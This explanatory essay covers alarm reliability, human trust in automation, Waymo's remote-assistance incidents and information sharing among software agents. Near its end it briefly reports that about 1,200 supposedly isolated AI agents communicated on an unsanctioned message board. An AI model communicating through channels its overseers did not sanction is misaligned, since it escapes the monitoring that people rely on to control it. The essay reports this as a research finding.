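If the car warns its driver only when both detectors raise an alarm, 90 percent of the warnings are true, but the car catches 90 percent of hazards instead of 95. If it warns when either detector raises an alarm, it catches nearly all hazards, but fewer than 5 percent of the warnings are true.

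The 90 percent figure depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes. Suppose a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from something that fools both, such as a steel plate on a bridge that two radars mistake for a stopped car. Both would then raise an alarm in 108 safe encounters instead of 10, and only about 46 percent of the warnings would be true. This small overlap would cause most of the joint false alarms, just as a small overlap in the hazards two detectors miss causes most of their joint misses.

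### When a warning is worth obeying

A warning can be worth obeying even if it is probably false. Let *p* be the probability of a hazard, *C* the cost of a needless response, and *B* the loss that a needed response avoids. Responding gains *pB* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C).

At the junction, responding to a false warning means waiting about five seconds. If the driver would accept ten hours of delay to avoid a collision, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the warning is right exceeds 5/36,005, or about 0.014 percent. An accuracy of 9 percent is far above this threshold, so the driver should wait every time.

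Hard braking on a motorway is different, because a car behind may not stop. If that risk makes needless braking a fifth as bad as the crash it is meant to avoid, the threshold rises to 1/6, or 17 percent, and the same warning falls below it. The driver could still ease off the accelerator, which is much less harmful. A late warning also raises the threshold, because *B* is halved if braking would prevent only half of the crashes.

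The rule also applies when there is no warning. With one detector, a hazard appears without a warning about once in 20,000 encounters. At that rate, stopping at every junction without a warning would rarely be worthwhile, but glancing takes so little effort that it may be.

The rule treats each alarm separately, but each false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next true one. A detector that misses more hazards could therefore protect more people, as an example with invented response rates shows. The single detector catches 95 of the 100 hazards, so if drivers responded to 60 percent of its warnings, they would respond to 57 hazards. A less sensitive detector might catch only 80 hazards but raise 100 false alarms instead of 999. If drivers responded to 90 percent of its warnings, they would respond to 72 hazards.

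Designers often choose the more sensitive detector despite its false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes frequent false alarms to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set the alarm threshold very low to minimise missed events. This makes sense if the only concern is hazards the detector misses, but people are also at risk when a driver ignores a correct warning.

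### What false alarms and misses do to behaviour

Psychologists distinguish compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no precautions while it is silent). In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures.

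Dixon and colleagues scored how well the students told failures from normal readings, using a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Students without an aid scored 3.03 and those with the miss-prone alarm scored 2.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students with the alarm that gave false warnings scored 2.04, so they would have done better without it. They also tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, even on trials when the alarm stayed silent and nothing was wrong, apparently because they were still checking the gauge.

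False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Misses reduced only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to every true alarm and found 95 percent of the failures it missed. Later experiments generally confirm that false alarms reduce both, but their results differ on whether misses also reduce compliance. One likely reason for the imbalance is that a false alarm interrupts people, whereas they may never notice a miss if nothing bad follows.

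These experiments made failures very common, and the groups were small. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) used more realistic material, short dashcam clips of real near-collisions. In its first experiment, 46 young drivers watched clips that all contained a hazard and indicated whether it was on the left or the right. In one block, three beeps accompanied 80 percent of the clips. When the beeps came half a second before the hazard began to develop, drivers located it about 0.4 seconds sooner than without them, which is 5.6 metres of travel at 50 km/h. These early beeps also lowered accuracy by about 3 percent. Beeps that came a tenth of a second late still helped.

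The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added false beeps and clips without hazards. The benefit disappeared, and drivers detected hazards no faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them, whether 80 percent or only half of the beeps were true.

This is a bad sign for a warning that is right 9 percent of the time, but results from other studies conflict with it. Song and Wolfe cite simulator experiments in which warnings made drivers brake sooner even when more than 20 percent were false alarms. They suggest that the number of false alarms may explain the difference, since several of the conflicting studies had eight or fewer per session, compared with at least 20 in their own. Their drivers also had nothing to do but watch a screen, and they located 93 percent of hazards, which left little room for improvement. Warnings might help a distracted driver more.

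Real crash records are more encouraging. Song and Wolfe cite two analyses of police-reported collisions that found lower crash rates in cars with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver when the car is about to hit something ahead. Drivers seem to get some benefit even though few of these warnings precede a real near-collision. But in an on-road study, drivers with these warnings also followed the car in front more closely, which used up some of the safety margin.

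People take time to regain trust in a system once they have lost it. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites earlier research showing that failures affect trust more than successes do, and that trust stabilises as people gain experience with a system. A carmaker can't control how much trust its drivers lose after an error in the way that a designer can adjust the penalty for one in MATE, the scoring method for shared perception.

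### One faulty aid among several

People often don't judge each of their aids separately, although a receiver can distrust one sender and keep using the others. In an early test by Keller and Rice, *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people watched two gauges while flying a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The participants did not fully separate the aids when deciding how much to depend on them.

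In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) gave participants eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were perfect and one was right 70 percent of the time. The imperfect aid's errors made participants depend less on the seven perfect aids as well, and its false alarms had a larger effect than its misses.

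Distrust doesn't always spread from a failed component to the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews experiments from the 1990s in which people supervising a simulated pasteurisation plant lost trust only in the part that failed. Most later studies with aviation gauges and drones found that distrust did spread. It spread even when people were shown how well each aid was performing, and even when four drones had different colours, sizes and wing shapes.

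Lopez and colleagues tested voices instead, in an experiment where 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. All four controls worked perfectly at first, then one became 60 percent reliable. When a single voice assistant ran every room, the students' trust changed for all four controls. When each room had an assistant with its own name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty control.

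But even with a single voice, the students cut back only on the faulty control. Their ratings changed more widely than their behaviour, perhaps because a mistake with the lights does no harm and the faulty room was easy to identify. A driver who gets a false warning of roadworks can't tell as easily which part of the system was wrong.

Trust may also spread less between aids that do different jobs. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) had people supervise three dissimilar automated tasks and found that trust fell only for the one that became unreliable. The study is a master's thesis, and Atchley acknowledges that coding faults in one task compromised the findings.

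Hazard warnings in a car do similar jobs and often share a chime and a screen, so distrust of one probably spreads easily to the others. A carmaker that adds an unreliable animal warning could make drivers slower to respond to a reliable warning of a queue ahead. Separate sounds or voices might limit this, but many different voices in one car would create other problems. It would be safer to leave out the least reliable source, or to let it slow the car slightly without alerting the driver.

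### Checking after a machine has checked

People can also depend on a machine too much. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received images on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects, and looked for any it had missed. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects were unmarked.

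Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The groups spent about the same time on the boards and uncovered about the same area with the mouse. Both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group looked at the defects but paid them less attention, much as pilots sometimes scan a cockpit display without noticing that the autopilot is in the wrong mode.

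They discuss this as possible social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Another explanation is that people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, even when they work alone. By the last quarter, students in the robot group had gone through 240 images without finding an unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. The experiment can't separate the two effects, and the result needs replication because the difference was less than one defect per person and the groups were small.

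The robot was still useful. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if students left its correct marks in place, the robot and student together missed about 1.7 defects per session, compared with about 19 for a student working alone. If students had stayed as alert after the robot's check as they were alone, the pair would have missed only about 0.8, so the students' reduced attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

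In a later study with human partners, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Neither inspector seemed to make less effort when the second couldn't see the first one's marks, which suggests hiding the marks as a remedy. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors, but found about as many targets, with fewer false alarms. In both arrangements, pairs found more targets than one person did.

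Two people watching at the same time don't always do better than one. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In another experiment, set in a simulated chemical plant, each member of a pair checked so much less that together they checked no more than one person alone.

When people inspect circuit boards or review recorded incidents, the machine can hide its result until they have finished. This doesn't work for a driver, because a warning is useful only if it comes before the driver has found the hazard. A driver with a good warning system is therefore always like the student working after the robot.

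Over-reliance is harder to correct if people don't notice that a machine is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI aid that became less reliable during the session. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5 percent reported it when asked directly about changes. Participants' average trust in the aid fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03, but so did their confidence in their own diagnoses. Some may have blamed themselves for the aid's errors.

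### Displays for pedestrians

An automated car may have no driver to wave a pedestrian across. Some designs therefore put a light, symbol or text on the outside of the car to show that it is giving way. Researchers call this an external human–machine interface, or eHMI.

*eHMI for All* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which participants met automated vehicles as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, sometimes while distracted. Their average trust rating was 3.72 when the vehicles had a display and 2.97 when they did not. Displays also raised ratings of how understandable the vehicles were from 3.11 to 3.93. Pedestrians gave higher trust ratings than cyclists or drivers. This is fairly strong evidence that people like the displays and feel they understand the vehicles better with them.

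Greater trust in a display is only limited evidence that pedestrians cross more safely, because trust and behaviour are loosely related. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which studied how people used an automated adviser, the correlation between trust and following the advice was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Greater trust also helps a pedestrian only when the display is correct.

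A display that wrongly indicates that the car will stop encourages a pedestrian to move into danger, as a false report of an empty lane would. The pedestrian can check the display by waiting to see the car slow down. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2 m/s², slows to about 43 km/h after one second and stops after 48 metres. A display that lights up when braking begins may let the pedestrian set off about a second sooner than the car's movement alone would.

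We can use the response rule to work out how reliable the display must be before a pedestrian should rely on it. Here the response is to wait for the car to slow, which takes one second longer than setting off when the display appears. Suppose the pedestrian would give up a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, to avoid a serious injury, and that 1 in 100 wrong displays leads to such an injury. The pedestrian should then wait unless the display is wrong less than about once in 315,000 crossings. A test with a few dozen participants can't show that a display is that reliable.

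The display also describes only the car that carries it. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a pedestrian may step out in front of the stopping car and into the path of another that hasn't detected them. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to study how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on such streets. It cites earlier experiments on overtrust in displays and the less careful crossing they can encourage.

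Supporters of displays can fairly reply that drivers' gestures are ambiguous too, and that a pedestrian who hesitates may step out just as the car starts moving again. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe, 2021) found that a display helped people understand an automated car's intentions and make better decisions. After the researchers explained how the display worked, participants hesitated no more than they did with a car driven by a person. But a carmaker can't brief every child and tourist who crosses the road, so the finding mainly supports using the same display on every make of car.

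Displays are easiest to justify when they report something the pedestrian can check, such as "stopping", and light up only once the car is slowing. A display that tells people to cross is the hardest to justify, because the other lanes may not be safe.

### Earthquake alerts on phones

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts may be the largest field test of shared sensing with the public. The sensor that detects when someone turns a phone sideways can also pick up the first waves of an earthquake. Google's servers compare signals from many phones and then alert people farther away. Google researcher Mostafa Mousavi explained to Harvard EPS (2026), his university department, that the system works because internet signals travel faster than seismic waves, not because it predicts earthquakes.

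*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three years, Google's earthquake warning system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts in 98 countries. Only three of the 1,279 alerts issued by March 2024 were false (Live Science, *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*), even though people constantly drop and shake their phones.

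Agreement between many phones explains much of this. One phone falling off a table looks nothing like thousands moving together, so independent errors almost never trigger an alert. Errors with a common cause still can, and they produced all three false alerts. Two came from thunderstorms and one from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate.

Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users* describes a survey answered by more than 1.5 million users. The alert came before they noticed the shaking for 36 percent, during it for 28 percent and afterwards for 23 percent, by their own account. Even so, 84 percent said they would trust the system more next time. This fits the laboratory finding that people tolerate bad timing better than false alarms. However, Google ran the survey, and people who had felt an earthquake may have been more willing to answer.

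Live Science also reports that 85 percent of people who experienced an earthquake received an alert. The survey covered only people who had received alerts, so it couldn't have measured this detection rate. The figure makes more sense as the share of alerted people who felt shaking.

The alerts also give the least time to the people who most need it. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99 percent of the alerts were true and that the median warning was 56 seconds, but that median applies to weak shaking. When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Marmara Ereğlisi in Turkey in 2025, the system detected it 5.3 seconds after it began and alerted over 16 million users.

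If the damaging waves travel at about 3.5 km/s, they had covered about 19 kilometres by the time the system detected the earthquake. Nobody within that distance could have received a warning in time. Someone 100 kilometres away would have had about 23 seconds, minus the time needed to deliver the alert. A 56-second warning would mean the person was more than 200 kilometres away.

The system's most serious failure came in February 2023, when it detected a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern Turkey but badly underestimated its size. As a result, very few people received the loudest alert, which tells them to take cover immediately. A monthly count of detected earthquakes includes this one as a success. A better measure would be the share of people exposed to dangerous shaking who received the right alert before the shaking reached them.

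Evidence for digital road alerts is much weaker. HAAS Alert sends warnings about stopped vehicles and emergency crews to car screens and navigation apps, and the automated-truck company Kodiak has adopted its service. According to a company press release quoted by The Trucker, drivers who receive the alerts slow down by an average of 17 percent. A driver who slowed by that much from 100 km/h would need about 31 percent less distance to brake. But the release doesn't name the studies behind the 17 percent figure, so the figure is a vendor's claim. The release also doesn't report how many alerts were false or whether the drivers would have slowed anyway when they saw the flashing lights.

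### Comparing the remedies

Graded alarms convey information that a single chime leaves out. With the two detectors in the table, a car could give a red warning when both raise an alarm and an amber one when only one does. Red warnings would be true 90 percent of the time and justify braking. Amber ones would be true 0.5 percent of the time, so a response would be worthwhile only if the loss it could prevent was at least 208 times the loss it caused. An amber warning should therefore prompt only a small response, such as a second look. Together the two grades would still cover 99.75 percent of hazards.

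However, drivers would get about 20 amber warnings for every red one, and nearly all the amber ones would be false. If drivers' distrust of amber warnings spreads to red ones, it could weaken their response to red. Different colours may not be enough to prevent this, given what happened with the coloured drones, so the red warning should probably have its own sound and the amber one should be silent. A graded system can also assign the wrong grade, as Google's did in 2023.

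Telling people how reliable an alarm is takes almost no effort. In an experiment on finding mines in sonar images, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that people trusted an automated aid more when they knew its false-alarm rate. But a driver who hears that the detector has "1 percent false alarms" will probably expect 99 percent of its warnings to be true, when only 9 percent are. It would be more useful to say "About one in ten of these warnings is right, and waiting takes five seconds," which also explains why it makes sense to obey a warning that is usually false.

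Telling people to expect false warnings doesn't by itself prevent the damage those warnings do. Dixon and colleagues told the students in their study which kind of error to expect, but those whose alarm gave false warnings still did worse than those with no alarm.

Giving a reason can help if it lets the driver check the warning. Unlike a chime, "Car from the left" directs the driver's eyes. Song and Wolfe cite an earlier experiment in which visual cues to a hazard's location helped people find it faster, even though only half of the cues were right. But wrong cues drastically reduced accuracy, because people looked in the wrong place. A car should therefore give a direction only when the direction is very likely to be right. A longer explanation has to wait until the danger has passed, but it could still stop the driver from dismissing a justified warning as false. For example, the screen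 could show that the car ahead had braked for a child the driver never saw.

Training probably works best when people experience the machine's errors themselves. Cymek describes a materials-testing study in which some participants were told that their partner was highly experienced, but the partner found only 66 percent of the defects. These participants searched as well as those who were told nothing about their partner. Airport security uses the same idea when it inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. A factory could similarly remove some of a robot's marks. Nobody should plant false hazards on a public road, but a simulator could show new drivers a warning that fails.

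None of these remedies will keep working if the share of true alarms changes and nobody notices. The medical experiment found that people using the system are poor judges of this share, so the operator should measure it. For example, the operator of a fleet could check its warnings against recorded video and investigate whenever at least four of the last ten were false. If 90 percent of warnings are normally true, ten warnings would trigger an unnecessary investigation about 1 percent of the time. If a shared fault cut the true share to 46 percent, as the steel bridge plate did, ten warnings would trigger an investigation about 90 percent of the time.

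## Asking people to interpret a scene for a machine

An automated car sometimes needs a remote human assistant to interpret its camera footage. The assistant's answer can be late or wrong, like any other shared signal, so the car needs a rule for how much weight to give it.

### The school bus in Austin

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from the other direction.

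NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed while it waited. The assistant replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

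The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No" on a clear morning in full daylight. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote assistance at seven companies, raises two possibilities: the assistant may have lacked an American driving licence, or a slow connection may have delivered an outdated picture. Neither looks like a good explanation. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines with local licences, but this one was in Michigan. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay for its American centres at 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were apparently out for much longer. The assistant may have misread the video or the question, or may have taken the four passing vehicles as a sign that the signals were off.

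### The recall and the recall query

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier for a different fault, described in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and emergency vehicles. After an update that reached most cars in mid-September 2025, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

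In January, the car stayed where it was until a person gave it a wrong answer. The November fix could have worked perfectly and still not prevented that, although the NTSB may yet find that the software also contributed, for example by giving the answer too much weight.

The Austin school district had already asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo refused, and that Waymo had received its twentieth citation by 1 December, after the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The January incident fell within the requested hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria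 a company should use to decide when to suspend operations, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead.

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened a recall query on Friday 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not reached a finding.

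The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't prove that it failed. The first known incident was eight weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks after the installation. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query and the weekly number had never changed, 86 percent would have come after the fix. If the weekly number had fallen by four fifths once the fix was installed, 56 percent still would have. But the fix was supposed to end this behaviour, so NHTSA needs to know how many of the later incidents had the old cause and how many followed a wrong answer from a person.

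Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but citations cover only incidents that somebody recorded and the police pursued, and schools close for much of the summer. In December 2025, Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That would have been a low standard on East Oltorf Street, where five other vehicles passed the same bus.

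### How much a "No" is worth

Suppose the car's software puts the probability that the bus's signals are active at 70 percent, and that the assistant answers such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. In 1,000 encounters like this, the signals are active in 700 and the assistant wrongly answers "No" in 35 of them. The signals are off in the other 300, and the assistant correctly answers "No" in 285. So the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

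35 / (35 + 285) ≈ 11 percent.

If wrongly passing the bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, then under the response rule used for warnings, the car should pass only when the chance that passing is wrong is below 1/101, or about 1 percent. At 11 percent, it should wait.

A "Yes" would raise the chance to 98 percent, so the car should wait after either answer, and the question was pointless on these figures. A single "No" would be enough to change the decision only if the car's initial estimate had been below about 16 percent, or if the assistant were wrong less than once in 230 answers. A car could do this calculation first and ask the assistant only when an answer could change what the car does next.

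A second, independent "No" would reduce the chance that the signals are active from 11 percent to 0.6 percent, which is low enough to pass. But two people watching the same poor video are not independent. If a tenth of their errors have a common cause, such as glare on the camera, two "No" answers leave a 1.8 percent chance that the signals are active. If half do, the chance is 6 percent. A second opinion is worth much more if it comes from another source, such as a different camera or a radio message from the bus.

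The same objection applies to combining the car's estimate with the assistant's answer. The car sends a question when its images are hard to interpret, and the assistant sees those same images. An assistant who is right 95 percent of the time in training may do worse on them. The company should measure accuracy on the questions that cars send, for example by checking a sample of answers against what the cameras showed a few seconds later.

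### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but occasionally ask a remote human assistant for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests rose sharply and formed a backlog. The slow responses added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

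The delays also affected emergency crews. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered them, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which caused the power failure. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so crews trying to get a car moved had to wait.

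An invented fleet shows how demand can outrun staff. The number of assistants busy at any moment is

cars × time per answer / time between questions.

If 1,000 cars each ask a question every 10 minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds, an average of 50 human assistants are busy at once. If a power failure makes each car ask every 2 minutes, that average rises to 250. Because questions arrive unevenly, even on a normal day the company would need about 57 assistants to answer roughly three quarters of the questions without a wait.

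If only 50 assistants are on duty when the lights go out, they can answer 100 questions a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 10 minutes. A car that normally asks every 2 minutes and waits 30 seconds for the answer drives for 1.5 minutes between questions. It would now drive for 1.5 minutes out of every 10. If cars stand still while they wait, about 850 would be stationary at any moment, even with each car's software working as intended. Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

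The 7,000 crossings don't fully explain the backlog. Even if each one had produced a 30-second question, answering them all would have taken 58 hours, or about eight hours for seven or eight people. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. The questions probably came in bursts, took longer to answer in gridlocked streets, or came from cars that were already stuck and so weren't counted among the 7,000 successful crossings. Outsiders can't tell which, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their assistants step in.

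More staff would help during a power failure, but a company can't keep five times its normal number on standby. It can instead reduce the number of questions they have to answer. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment. After the failure, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because one piece of information about the city replaces thousands of separate questions, but an error in that information would reach every car at once.

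A fleet also needs a plan for questions that nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that an Aurora driverless lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. In letters to the same senator, Motional describes stopping safely and sending staff to the car if necessary, and Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will take robotaxis out of service if it has to. Zoox's approach seems the most useful in a city-wide failure, because it limits demand before a queue forms. Pulling over is safe for one car but can block a street when dozens do it together. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to work out which to free first.

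### Wording the question

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the assistant can't see the signals. It would be clearer to ask what the assistant sees and offer a list of answers: red lights flashing, stop arm out, neither, or view blocked. The software can then apply the traffic law, which varies between states, so the assistant doesn't need to know the Texas rules on oncoming traffic.

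The question should also be worded so that the car waits if the assistant overlooks something. If the car asks whether the bus's stop arm is out, an assistant who overlooks the arm will say "No" and the car will go. If it instead asks the assistant to confirm that the arm is folded against the bus, an assistant who can't find the arm can't confirm that, so the car will wait.

Every question needs a "cannot tell" answer. Suppose that the video is too poor to judge in 6 percent of questions, and that assistants who have to guess are wrong half the time. Those guesses account for 3 of the 5 percentage points of error in the earlier example. With a "cannot tell" option, the error rate would fall to 2 percent, and the chance that the signals are active after a "No" would be 5 percent instead of 11. However, for 6 percent of its questions, the car would wait and not get a yes or no.

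Assistants will use "cannot tell" only if it doesn't count against them. According to its letter to the senator, Waymo measures assistants by correctness and handling time, and immediately suspends their certification after a mistake until they retrain. A company that scores assistants on speed should count a justified "cannot tell" as correct, because otherwise they will have a reason to guess.

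### What the assistant sees

A still picture is a poor way to judge a flashing light because it may catch the lamp between flashes. A few seconds of video would avoid this, and a close-up of the stop arm would help even more, since the arm doesn't flash. The assistant also needs to know how old the picture is.

Deciding when to show the assistant the car's own guess is harder. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the question, and the assistant approves it or suggests another. This saves time, but in the circuit-board experiment, people who saw a robot's marks found fewer of the defects the robot had missed. For a question such as the one in Austin, the car could hide its guess until the assistant has answered. If the guess and the answer disagree, the car can stay stopped while a second person looks at a different camera view.

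### When the car may overrule the answer

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more plausible when the car's sensors can check the advice. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and stay stopped. Waymo has published video of a car delaying a suggested route for this reason. But a car asks whether a bus's signals are active because its software is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Detecting a clear road past the bus doesn't help the car check the answer, because the law also protects children who haven't stepped out yet.

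Treating the two answers differently would be safer. If the answer is "Yes, the signals are active", the car should stay stopped whatever its own estimate. A "No" should only lower the estimate, as in the calculation above, and the car should move only if the result falls below the threshold. The car should keep examining the bus after the answer arrives and stop again if its estimate rises.

People's answers and instructions should also expire, because they describe the scene at the moment they were given. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a recall that followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view or from directing traffic. The car needs a new answer if it can no longer see the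 officer, or if ten seconds have passed since a remote assistant looked at the bus.

### Which questions should default to waiting

The car needs a default action for when it gets no answer or an unclear one. Waiting is the right default when a wrong decision to go could kill somebody and the delay will be short, but a bad one when the stopped car is the hazard, as it was for the ambulance in San Francisco.

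| Question | Harm if the car wrongly goes | Harm if it wrongly waits | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the school bus's signals active? | It may hit a child | A short delay, because the bus soon leaves | Wait |
| Is this traffic light out of order? | It may hit crossing traffic | It blocks the junction | Treat it as a four-way stop |
| Is the lorry ahead parked? | It may meet oncoming traffic | A long delay | Wait, then edge out until its sensors can see past |
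| Does the fire engine behind need to get by? | It moves aside for nothing | It delays the fire crew | Move aside if the space is clear |

Waiting is enough only for the bus question. In the other cases, the car needs a slow, reversible way to proceed without help, which also shortens the queue for assistants.

### Hazard reports from the public

Drivers who report a crash or an object on the road through a navigation app also interpret a scene for a machine. Nobody has trained them or checked their eyesight, but they see the scene in person rather than on video. Several drivers passing at different times also provide more independent evidence than two assistants looking at the same screen, so Google's Waze app shows reports to other drivers and lets them confirm that the hazard is still there or mark it as gone.

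Some people deliberately give false reports. In June 2016, the Washington Post described a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, who was tired of the traffic Waze was sending down his street. Every rush hour he reported a crash, a speed trap or another obstruction there, hoping the app would send drivers elsewhere. He did this for two weeks before Waze removed him, apparently because it had detected the false reports.

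The lie lasted two weeks, even though any passing driver could have refuted it. One difficulty is that most drivers don't respond. If 5 percent do, a road with 200 Waze users an hour gets a response about every 6 minutes, but a residential street with 20 users an hour gets only one an hour. A successful false report reduces responses further, because it diverts the drivers who could have contradicted it.

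The app can also use the speed of passing phones, which doesn't require anyone to press a button. If several cars drive through a supposed crash at normal speed, the report is probably false or out of date. If the app has diverted everyone, it could still send an occasional driver down the street to check. That driver would lose a few minutes if the crash turned out to be real.

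## Sharing observations among software agents

Waze users choose a hazard from a short menu, so the app has only a few kinds of claim to check. Language model agents usually report to each other in ordinary sentences. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses each step and can use tools such as web search or a file system.

Suppose a company uses several agents to free up space on its servers. One checks the backup system and reports, "Last night's backup is complete." A coordinating agent passes this on, and a third agent deletes the old copy of the customer database. Like a report of an empty lane, this message can lead to an action that nobody can undo if the message is wrong.

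### How agents pass on what they find

When the backup agent messages the deleting agent directly, the deleting agent sees the original wording and can ask a follow-up question. In larger groups, agents often send reports up a chain, where a coordinator condenses them. "The log is marked complete, but the file wouldn't open" can then become "backups fine". If such a caveat has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of four summaries, it has about a 66 percent chance of reaching the end of the chain.

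Agents can also write notes to a shared memory for others to read later. This is convenient when agents start and stop, but a note can remain after the facts it describes have changed and the agent that wrote it has stopped. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how honest agents can keep a false claim in circulation by remembering and republishing it after the agents that invented it have stopped.

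For software agents, tool outputs such as log files and search results are the closest equivalent to direct sensing. An agent that reads a backup log itself doesn't depend on another agent's description of it, but a web page is still text that a stranger wrote.

Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody designed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026), a report by staff of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

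### What a sentence leaves out

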